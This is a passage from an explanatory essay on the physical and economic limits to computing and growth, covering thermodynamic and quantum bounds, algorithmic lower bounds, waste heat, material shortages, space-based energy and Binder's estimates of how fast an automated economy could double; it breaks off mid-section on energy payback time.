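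Buying ten times as many chips to save nine-tenths of the electricity would be a bad bargain at the prices Ho and colleagues give for 2023. An H100 cost $30,000 and its electricity about $3,000 over five years, so the total cost would rise from $33,000 to about $300,000. Reversible chips would become more attractive if hardware got much cheaper while electricity didn't.

Engineers had built reversible circuits by 2000, and Lloyd reports that they wasted considerably less energy than ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues still describe the approach as very challenging for digital chips, partly because signals would have to arrive in sync.

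Even a perfectly reversible machine would give off some heat, because it would make mistakes. Errors are random information, and erasing them releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. With one error in a million operations, though, this minimum would be only a millionth of the minimum for a machine that erased a bit at every step.

### Colder surroundings

The minimum heat is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 K could erase 100 times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. On Earth, the energy needed for refrigeration would cancel out this gain. To move heat Q from a cold computer at temperature T₁ to surroundings at T₂, a perfect refrigerator needs at least Q × (T₂ − T₁)/T₁ of extra energy. Erasing one bit releases at least Q = kT₁ ln 2, so the total is at least kT₂ ln 2, the same as the minimum without cooling.

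Cooling therefore saves energy only where the surroundings are already cold, such as in deep space. But cold objects shed heat slowly, because the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. At 30 K, a radiator gives off a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre as it does at 300 K. Each joule erases ten times as many bits, so each square metre supports a thousandth as many erasures per second. A cold computer suits someone with plenty of time and space but little energy, which probably doesn't describe a company in the middle of an AI takeoff.

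### Operations per second

Separate limits apply to speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. The mass contains energy mc², and h converts energy into a frequency. For one kilogram, this gives:

(9.0 × 10^16 joules) / (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second

Lloyd notes that physicists have criticised limits of this kind for misreading the uncertainty principle. A 1998 theorem has a firmer basis. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, prove that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least h/4E to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it started in. (They measure E from the lowest energy that the system can have.)

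A quantum state is like a set of clock hands, one for each energy level, that turn at speeds proportional to their energy. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one once the hands cancel out. For a given average energy E, the fastest arrangement has two hands of equal length, one with zero energy and the other with 2E. The first stays still while the second takes h/4E to make half a turn, after which they point in opposite directions and cancel out.

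If each logical operation requires a change of this kind, a computer with energy E can do at most 4E/h operations per second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could do 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second if all its energy went into computing. For a long series of different states, Margolus and Levitin find that the maximum is half as high, or about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the bound exactly, and excludes any with enough noise to give every possible state some probability.

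Unlike the joules in the Landauer calculation, these are energy that the computer contains while it works, and it can use the same joule again and again. The limit doesn't depend on the computer's design, because splitting the energy between twice as many circuits makes each half as fast.

Lloyd's machine could reach its top speed only by turning all of its matter into energy. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one in 10^10 operations went wrong, the machine would have to give off 4 × 10^26 watts to correct the errors, slightly more than the Sun's output.

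A computer made of ordinary matter is more plausible, but heat would stop it long before it reached the speed limit. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, the computer would perform about 10^40 operations per second. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, it would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts, about 170 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

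### Jordan's challenge

The limit on computers derived from Margolus and Levitin's theorem assumes that each operation takes the machine to a state fully distinguishable from the previous one. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes quantum computers for which this isn't true.

In these designs, the computer contains an internal clock that counts its completed steps. Jordan starts the clock spread over a range about as wide as the whole computation, rather than at a single point. Each step then produces a state that overlaps almost completely with the previous one, so the computer can complete any number of steps while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. Nobody could say exactly when each step happens, but the steps happen in the right order. In one version, the computer adds idle steps before and after the real work, and a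 measurement at the end finds a finished answer at least 88% of the time.

The number of operations per second for each joule can therefore be as large as you like. Jordan doesn't think this means computers could be infinitely fast, and leaves open whether such a machine could cope with noise. The machine's speed also grows without limit only if the forces between its parts do. But a maximum speed can't be derived from energy alone. It also requires assumptions about physics, such as how closely a computer can pack its bits and how fast signals can travel between them.

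With those assumptions, there is again a limit. In a litre containing 10^25 atoms, neighbouring atoms are about 5 × 10^-10 metres apart, and light crosses that gap in 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds. If each pair of neighbours did one operation in that time, the computer would do about 3 × 10^42 per second, or 300 times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter. Jordan's loophole therefore makes little difference to how far away the limit is, at least for computers made of atoms.

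### Bits in a region

For a sphere of radius R containing energy E, the Bekenstein bound puts the maximum number of bits at:

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so Lloyd's computer could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's own estimate, which comes from counting the states of hot radiation in the same volume, is much lower, at about 2 × 10^31.

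The Bekenstein bound is so loose here because only black holes reach it. A black hole made from the one-kilogram computer would be about 10^-27 metres across, hold only 4 × 10^16 bits, and evaporate after about 10^-19 seconds.

Lloyd thinks computers could approach the limits on memory more easily than the limits on speed. Storing one bit per atom, or about 10^25 bits in a kilogram, would come within a factor of two million of his estimate of the memory limit, and would not require the matter to explode. Reading the information might still be a problem. At 10^12 bits per second, reading 10^23 bits, about 1% of the total, one after another would take about 3,000 years.

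### The whole future of the universe

Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Lloyd's estimate that if Moore's law continued, it would take 250 years to get from the computers of 2000 to the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer. People could then build more computers, but the universe also limits how many they could build.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much energy people could ever collect for computing. They imagine machines spreading out from Earth at nearly the speed of light, turning all the matter they meet into radiation and beaming it home. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, energy sent from beyond about 7 billion light-years would never arrive. The expansion also stretches the radiation on its way back, reducing its energy. In total, people could collect about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, or 1/64 of the energy initially in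 the part of the universe from which signals can reach them.

The expansion also gives empty space a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10^-30 K. If processing a bit takes kT ln 2 of energy at that temperature, the available energy is enough for 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Leaving computers where the matter is and sending home only the results would allow about a sixth as many bits.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. This matches growth from a single bit to 1.35 × 10^120, which takes 399 doublings, or about 599 years at 18 months each. But computers are already well past one bit. If growth started from the 5 × 10^22 operations that one H100 can do in 18 months, and each operation counted as one bit, only about 485 years would be left. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Krauss put the limit at under 400 years in a later lecture.

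Even that is far too generous, because collecting the energy would take billions of years. The calculation also assumes that the computer erases every bit, so a reversible machine might do better. Neither point changes the result that doubling every 18 months must end within a few centuries.

### Limits on algorithms

Physics limits how many operations a computer can do. Working out how many a problem needs takes mathematics, and some of the best-known answers were only conjectures.

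3-SAT is a good example. The problem starts with a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each of which can be met in any of three ways, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A computer has to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. With n variables, there are 2^n choices to check. At 400 variables, this is 2.6 × 10^120, about twice Krauss and Starkman's limit for the entire universe.

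A brute-force search for a solution to 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, may have to check all 2^n ways of setting its n variables to true or false. Better algorithms check far fewer. But in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that any algorithm's worst-case time grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists have used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

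AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) time, leaving out constant factors, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Computers have checked versions of both proofs.

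The new algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while Krauss and Starkman's limit has 121, so no computer in our universe could store a problem big enough to benefit. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use for such problems.

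The refutation is still a reason to be careful with conjectured limits. People had treated the hypothesis as good evidence that much faster algorithms didn't exist, and for more than 25 years nobody found one. The most famous such conjecture, that P and NP are different, implies that no algorithm can solve problems like 3-SAT in a time that grows as a fixed power of their size. That conjecture remains open, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

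A minimum is much stronger when a computer can check its proof, and OpenAI has now produced such a proof for matrix multiplication. The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected it to reach 2 eventually. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026 and released a proof in November that it can't go any lower. OpenAI also wrote the result for the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the October method.

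The November paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications or divisions for multiplying n × n matrices, n^(9/4)/2, though the Lean version covers only the exponent. For n = 10,000, this is 5 × 10^8, compared with 10^12 for the usual method. If the formula is right, no exact method can cut the number of multiplications at this size by more than a factor of 2,000, however capable AI becomes. This is about 3.3 orders of magnitude, much less than the 12 that Forethought expects from software. Maier doesn't expect the result to change practical computing, so the real savings are likely to be far smaller.

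The other improvements in software would have to come from doing fewer multiplications, using smaller matrices or accepting approximate answers. The theorem doesn't limit any of these, because it applies only to exact methods that work for all matrices. Mathematicians haven't proved a useful minimum for the computation needed to learn something, and that minimum matters far more for AI.

### Which limit comes first

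The table shows how far each physical limit is from present hardware. The starting point is an H100 for CMOS chips and 10^13 FLOP per joule for the Landauer limit. For speed and memory, it's a one-kilogram machine that matches an H100, which I take to perform 10^18 elementary operations per second and store 6 × 10^11 bits.

| Limit | What it limits | Orders of magnitude left | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
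| Present chip technology (CMOS) | Operations per joule | 2.3 | 8 |
| Landauer, with reliable bits | Operations per joule | 4.5–5.5 | 15–18 |
| Landauer, at the bare minimum | Operations per joule | 6.5 | 22 |
| One bit per atom | Bits per kilogram | 13 | 44 |
| Ordinary matter at Lloyd's speed | Operations per second per kilogram | 22 | 73 |
| Bekenstein | Bits in a one-kilogram litre | 30 | 101 |
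| Margolus–Levitin | Operations per second per kilogram | 33 | 109 |

Heat would constrain computing before the limits on speed do. If efficiency doubled every year, engineers would reach the limits of CMOS in about eight years and the Landauer limit in about 22, while the limits on speed would still be decades away. Bremermann's limit is only a few times lower than the Margolus–Levitin limit, so using it instead wouldn't change the order.

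The nearest limits are also the easiest to get around. Engineers could replace CMOS, and reversible computing could get past Forethought's limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. There is no known way around the Bekenstein bound, but it's so far off that it's almost no help in predicting an AI takeoff. For forecasts covering this century, the practical question is whether anyone can make reversible computers cheap enough to use on a large scale. If nobody can, AI developers will need better software or more energy once chips get near the Landauer limit.

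## Limits set by energy, waste heat, materials and distance

Once chips stop getting more efficient, doubling computing means doubling the energy it uses. World energy use could still grow much more, but Murphy shows with a simple calculation how quickly steady growth uses up even enormous supplies.

### From the deserts to the galaxy

Over the past century, world energy use has typically grown by 2–3% a year. Murphy uses 2.3% to keep the arithmetic easy, since energy use then grows tenfold each century. His first calculation started from 12 terawatts (trillion watts), which is now out of date. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts.

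About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, which reflects 30% of it. Land covers 28% of the surface. If panels with an efficiency of 20% covered all of it, they would supply:

174,000 × 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.2 ≈ 6,800 terawatts

This is about 360 times present use and would leave nowhere to grow food. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach that level in about 255 years.

| Energy supply | Terawatts | Years from 12 TW | Years from 19 TW | Doublings from 19 TW |
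|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 6,800 | 275 | 255 | 8.5 |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 400 | 380 | 12.6 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1,350 | 1,330 | 44 |
| 100 billion Suns (the Milky Way) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2,450 | 2,430 | 81 |

Updating the starting point brings every date forward by only 20 years. The dates depend far more on the growth rate. Energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at that rate it would reach the Sun's total output in about 1,800 years.

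Murphy doesn't forecast any of this. He thinks energy use will probably peak much sooner, possibly within decades, because fossil fuels made most of the past growth possible. They still provide 86% of the world's energy.

The first row also casts doubt on part of Forethought's estimate of how far chip production could grow. Forethought assumed that solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. That would be 57,000 terawatts, nearly half the sunlight Earth absorbs. Ordinary panels on land would allow about three fewer doublings.

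Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its use has recently grown about 15% a year. They then consider what would happen if all energy use grew that fast, and find that it would match the Sun's output in about 200 years.

Fusion could not sustain rapid growth in energy use for long. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to meet present demand for 25 billion years, but it would last only about 147 years if demand grew by 15% a year. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the heat from burning it would bring the oceans to boiling point about 80 years before the fuel ran out.

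### How waste heat warms the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space. According to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people add heat, the planet therefore warms until it radiates the extra amount. Let q be the added heat as a fraction of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If nothing else changes:

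new temperature = old temperature × (1 + q)^(1/4)

The Earth's surface averages about 288 K, or 15°C. Adding heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would raise this to 288 × 1.01^(1/4) = 288.7 K, a warming of about 0.7°C. That much heat is about 1,200 terawatts, or 64 times present energy use, which is six doublings away.

Waste heat from today's energy use warms the planet by about 0.01°C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts this heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added.

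The table counts all energy use as added heat, as if it came from fossil fuels, fission or fusion.

| Warming | Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from 19 TW | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | 6.0 | 180 |
| 6°C | 8.6% | 9.1 | 275 |
| 42°C | 72% | 12.2 | 365 |
| 85°C (water boils) | 181% | 13.5 | 405 |

The middle two rows are Balbi and Lingam's thresholds. Ecosystem simulations suggest that a rapid warming of about 6°C could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At around 42°C, the planet would probably start losing its water to space.

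The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Balbi and Lingam checked it against a climate model's projection for the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming from waste heat, and the model gave 0.44–0.54°C.

They also apply the argument to other planets. Even on a planet at the cold outer edge of the zone where liquid water can exist, growth in energy use of 1% a year or more would make the planet uninhabitable within a thousand years. Better efficiency hardly changes this, because even if people somehow cut waste heat to a tenth, growth of 2.3% a year would bring it back to the old level in a century.

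### Why solar panels add less heat

Most of the sunlight a solar panel collects would have warmed the ground anyway. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on ground that reflects 20 and absorbs 80. A panel that reflects 5 units absorbs 95, so it adds 15 units of heat to the planet, including the heat released when its electricity is used. If the panel is 20% efficient, it supplies 20 units of electricity.

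A fission or fusion plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would release 60 units of heat to supply the same 20 units of electricity, and all of that heat would be extra. In this example, nuclear power adds four times as much heat to the Earth as solar power does.

How much less heat solar power adds than nuclear depends on how much sunlight the ground reflects and how efficient the panel is. Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar energy adds at most about 0.3 units of heat per unit of energy, but they assume perfectly efficient panels. In a bright desert that reflects 35% of sunlight, the panel in the example would add 30 units of heat, half as much as the nuclear plant.

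Satellites that beamed solar power down to Earth would not have this advantage, because they would bring in sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet.

### Ceilings on Earth's economy

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, derive a limit on GDP from the heat limit. They assume that economic growth stops once the planet is 7°C warmer than before industrialisation, and that greenhouse gases cause either 2°C or 5°C of that warming. They also assume that renewable energy adds no heat but is limited by how much land people would give up for it.

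The conversion from energy to GDP uses data from 1960 to 2015, when a doubling of energy use went with a 2.8-fold increase in GDP.

| Energy sources | Greenhouse warming | Largest possible GDP (2017 = 1) | Years to reach it at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables, little land | 5°C | 1.3 | 13 |
| Renewables, more land | 2°C | 14 | 134 |
| Renewables plus fusion or space solar | 5°C | 1,784 | 378 |
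| Renewables plus fusion or space solar | 2°C | 7,003 | 447 |

In the last row, energy use grows only about 410-fold. The remaining factor of 17 in GDP growth comes from assuming that a relationship observed over 55 years will hold for more than four centuries. If GDP grew only in proportion to energy, the economy would reach the limit after about 300 years. The energy figure is more useful for an industrial explosion, because energy use can double fewer than nine times before reaching the limit, however much people value what the economy makes.

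A sunshade could raise the limit. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that blocking 2% of sunlight would take a swarm of space mirrors weighing about ten million tonnes. In the third scenario, this sunshade would triple the maximum GDP, an increase that 2% annual growth would use up in less than 60 years.

*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), a discussion paper from the economists' network IZA, applies the waste-heat limit to superintelligence. Naudé supposes that a superintelligent AI raises GDP growth to 35% a year and calculates that the oceans would boil 26 to 30 years later. Naudé assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as GDP, or 31.5% a year, which gives 30 years. The 26-year figure is inconsistent with this assumption because it comes from dividing by 35%, the growth rate of GDP.

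The 0.9 is also doubtful because Naudé describes it as a correlation. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, not which one grows faster.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all the energy as new heat released on Earth. Boiling the oceans would take 220,000 terawatts, nearly twice the sunlight that Earth absorbs, so solar panels on the ground could never supply it. An economy running on fusion could in principle produce that much power, but its owners would have strong reasons to stop increasing their energy use long before that point.

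If energy use grew by 31.5% a year, waste heat would warm the planet by 0.7°C after about 13 years and by 6°C after 20. If energy use doubled every year, in line with Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, warming would reach those levels after six and nine years. A fast industrial explosion could therefore reach the heat limit within a decade of starting, unless it relied on sunlight or moved its factories off the planet.

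### Which materials run short

Builders would run short of some elements well before their panels covered the land. Suppose an automated economy wanted solar power quickly and made its panels from thin films of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs nearly all the light it can use in a layer half a micrometre thick. The panels might weigh only 100 grams per square metre and last a year. Including cables, converters and batteries, the system would need these amounts:

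| Element | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Supply at which reserves run out (TW) | Doublings from 19 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 61 | 1.7 |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 69 | 1.9 |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 | 4.8 |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| Lead | 61 | 95 | 1,600 | 6.4 |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | 3,200 | 7.4 |

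Zinc and carbon would last until panels covered all the land, at about 6,000 terawatts for this design.

Reserves include only what mining companies can extract profitably today, so they aren't a firm limit. Seawater contains about 14,000 times as much iodine as the reserves, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium goes only into the light-absorbing layer, and engineers could probably design a layer without it. Ordinary silicon panels need neither element but take much more energy to make.

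Copper is a more serious problem because the system uses so much of it. All known copper deposits, including those that aren't yet worth mining, would support about 1,700 terawatts. Aluminium could replace copper in many of the cables. Nickel goes mostly into the batteries, so factories could use much less of it by running only in daylight.

Because the panels last only a year, the builders would also have to recycle almost everything. If a 1,000-terawatt system lost 5% of its copper each year, it would need 44 million tonnes of new copper a year to stay the same size.

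These shortages could slow growth or force builders to change their designs. They are weaker limits than waste heat, since most of the scarce elements have substitutes.

### Energy beyond Earth

The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If people captured all the sunlight reaching Earth, collecting the rest of the Sun's output would allow about 31 more doublings of energy use.

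The solar system has enough material to surround the Sun with collectors, at least if they are thin. A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. Covering it with film weighing 100 grams per square metre would take 2.8 × 10^22 kilograms of material, or about two-fifths of the mass of the Moon. A solid shell four millimetres thick would take about as much material as the Earth contains.

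Heat is less of a problem in space, because people can add radiating surface as they add collectors. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a flat black sheet that radiates from both sides settles at about 58°C, even if it first turns some of the light into electricity for chips on its back. A swarm dense enough to catch all the Sun's light would run at about 120°C at that distance, and cooler further out.

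This works only if people use the energy in space. Computing suits this better than most industries, because a data centre in orbit needs to send only its results to Earth.

On 25 November 2026, the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). SpaceX calls the project Starmind. In its application, the company cited progress towards a civilisation that uses all the energy its star puts out.

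The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The licence requires the first one to be in orbit by November 2033 and the rest by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Nvidia has announced a computing platform for them called Kyber Galaxy (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

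Even the full fleet would produce little power compared with the limits above. If every satellite were a solid square of solar panels 75 metres wide and 25% efficient, a million of them would produce about 1.9 terawatts, a tenth of present world energy use. The real figure would almost certainly be much lower.

Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of the chips. SpaceX says its goal needs thousands of launches a year. It has clearance to launch its Starship rocket, which has reached orbit twice, about 145 times a year. (Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the regulator over the plan.) These limits are good evidence against a large fleet in the next few years, but weaker evidence about what an economy with abundant robot labour could launch.

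Hein and Rudelle point out that once the Earth's economy reached its limit, keeping total growth at just 1% a year would make the space economy larger than Earth's within 70 years. If the total doubled every year, that would take one year.

### Growth at the speed of light

After the Sun, the next large source of energy is other stars, so distance becomes the limit. The supply of starlight and atoms within reach grows with the cube of the distance people have travelled. Even at the speed of light, expansion can sustain growth at a yearly rate r only out to a distance of 3/r light-years.

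At Murphy's 2.3%, that distance is about 130 light-years. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures imply roughly one star as bright as the Sun for every 250 cubic light-years nearby, so a sphere of that radius holds about 37,000 of them. Energy use would match their combined output after about 1,800 years, and growth would then have to slow. Murphy himself says that his last milestone, using the energy of the whole galaxy after some 2,400 years, is impossible because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

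From then on, energy use can grow no faster than the cube of time. Each doubling requires the radius to increase by 26%, so it takes 26% longer than the one before.

| Distance reached (light-years) | Sun-like stars within reach | Years until the next doubling, at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 16,000 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 16 million | 260 |

Growth slows further beyond this, because the Milky Way's disc is only about a thousand light-years thick. Once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars reached rises roughly with the square of distance instead of the cube. Long-run growth is therefore exponential at first, then much slower.

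Faster exponential growth ends more abruptly. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would go from today's level to the Sun's whole output in 44 years. It couldn't then keep up that pace, because the nearest other star is more than four light-years away. The rest of the galaxy has enough energy for about 36 more doublings, but light from here takes more than 70,000 years to reach the far side. Even if ships travelled at the speed of light, growth would average about 0.03% a year. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates that settling the whole galaxy would take between ten million and a billion years.

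## How fast an automated economy could grow

The faster an economy grows, the sooner it reaches physical limits. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy people use now, which leaves room for 11.6 doublings. Those doublings would take 352 years at Murphy's 2.3% annual growth, less than 12 years if the economy doubled every year, and less than one year if it doubled every month.

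Whether any economy could double that fast depends largely on how quickly fully automated factories could produce more factories. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tries to estimate this from government data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

### How fast machines can make machines

The data come from input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Other government figures show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how quickly they wear out.

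The von Neumann growth rate of an economy like this is the fastest rate at which it can keep growing if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate it.

A toy economy with two industries shows how it works. Suppose there are only steel mills and workshops, and both use the same kind of machine, which needs no workers. In a year, a machine in a mill makes 10 tonnes of steel, and a machine in a workshop builds two new machines from 5 tonnes each. If w is the share of machines in workshops, the number of machines grows each year by whichever of these is smaller:

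limit set by workshops: 2w

limit set by steel: 10(1 − w) / 5 = 2(1 − w)

Growth is fastest when w is one half. With 100 machines, the 50 in mills make 500 tonnes of steel, and the 50 in workshops turn it into 100 new machines. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore 100% a year. An economy with a different mix starts more slowly, even if it sends every new machine where it helps most:

| Year | Machines in mills | Machines in workshops | New machines | Growth |
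|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 100% |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 360 | 100% |

The economy would also have to build the robots that replace workers. If every machine needed a robot to run it, and each robot took a tenth as much steel and workshop time to build as a machine, the maximum growth rate would fall from 100% to 91%.

For hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes a matrix equation:

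x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of each industry's output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment the industries need to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g at which the two sides of the equation can be equal without any industry's output being negative.

The real economy grows at far below its maximum rate because labour is scarce. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital.

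### A doubling in about a year

Binder assumes that machines can do all the work and that technology otherwise stays as it is. A robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour produces about $260,000 of value a year, so its $30,000 body pays for itself in six weeks. The table shows the doubling time in months as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. Each row includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

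| Assumption | Plants keep present hours | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots would probably run plants somewhere between the last two columns, so the economy would double in about a year if people consumed nothing. The bottom row comes from a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save. In an August 2026 article, Binder gives a simpler estimate, a doubling time of 20 months if people consume half of all output.

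Giving up fossil fuels would also slow growth. If the whole economy ran on electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, and its plants ran day and night, it would double in about 22 months at 2023 costs or 18 months at the costs projected for 2030. These figures leave out consumption and delays. An economy that gave up fossil fuels and consumed half its output might take three years or more to double.

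In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of replacing workers raises the doubling time from 11 months to 18. That is still extremely fast by today's standards, but it's a large change. The cost therefore matters more than Binder suggests in the August article, where he says that even a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly.

### Poorer ores and construction delays

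Growth uses up the best ores first. If ore contains half as much metal, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder expects it to reach about 0.15% by the time the economy is ten times its present size, when each tonne would take roughly three times as much mining equipment. But mining metals is a small part of production, so realistic increases for all of them lower the growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. (These rates assume continuous compounding, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate.)

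Oil is a bigger problem. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, and Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large with present methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. The economy would therefore have to switch away from oil within about two doublings, regardless of climate policy.

Construction delays reduce growth because builders have to commit materials long before a factory produces anything. If a is the growth rate without delays, and each new machine starts work τ years after its materials leave the economy, the growth rate g satisfies:

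g = a × e^(−gτ)

A one-year construction delay lowers the growth rate from 0.8 to 0.49 per year, so the doubling time rises from 10 months to 17. Machines ten times as productive would double their number in about a month without the delay, but in five months with it. The faster growth would be without the delay, the more it depends on how quickly people or robots can build.

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. The average delay between installing a part and using it is only about half the construction time, since builders install the last parts just before the factory opens. Even if buildings had an average delay of two years, the economy in Binder's model would double in about 17 months.

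### Getting there from today's economy

Like the toy economy with too few workshops, the United States has the wrong mix of industries for maximum growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of its output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the quickest way to shift to that mix without reducing anyone's present consumption.

Machinery and metal production double within months. Power generation takes much longer to double because it needs so much equipment. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes half a year to start operating, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again after another 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70% hardly speeds up growth, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster.

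If the remaining doublings each took 20 months, energy use would take about 22 years from the start of full automation to grow 3,000-fold, compared with 12 years if it doubled every year. The first two doublings would take nearly a third of the 22 years.

An automated economy could also use methods that suit it better. Companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive and workers needed offices, canteens and driver's cabs. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes these, brings average plants closer to the best ones, and replaces durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because the economy will be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out.

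Binder's estimate also allows industries to go back to older methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel, which is worthwhile once robots are cheap. Combining these changes cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is most confident about removing offices and other things that only human workers need. How much cheaper and flimsier equipment could get is much less certain, because it depends on the engineering of each machine.

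### Energy payback time

With better technology, growth might be faster still, but an energy system has to produce the energy that goes into building the next one. Its energy payback time is how long this takes. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if everything else were free and all the energy went into new panels, the stock of panels could grow by at most a tenth a day:

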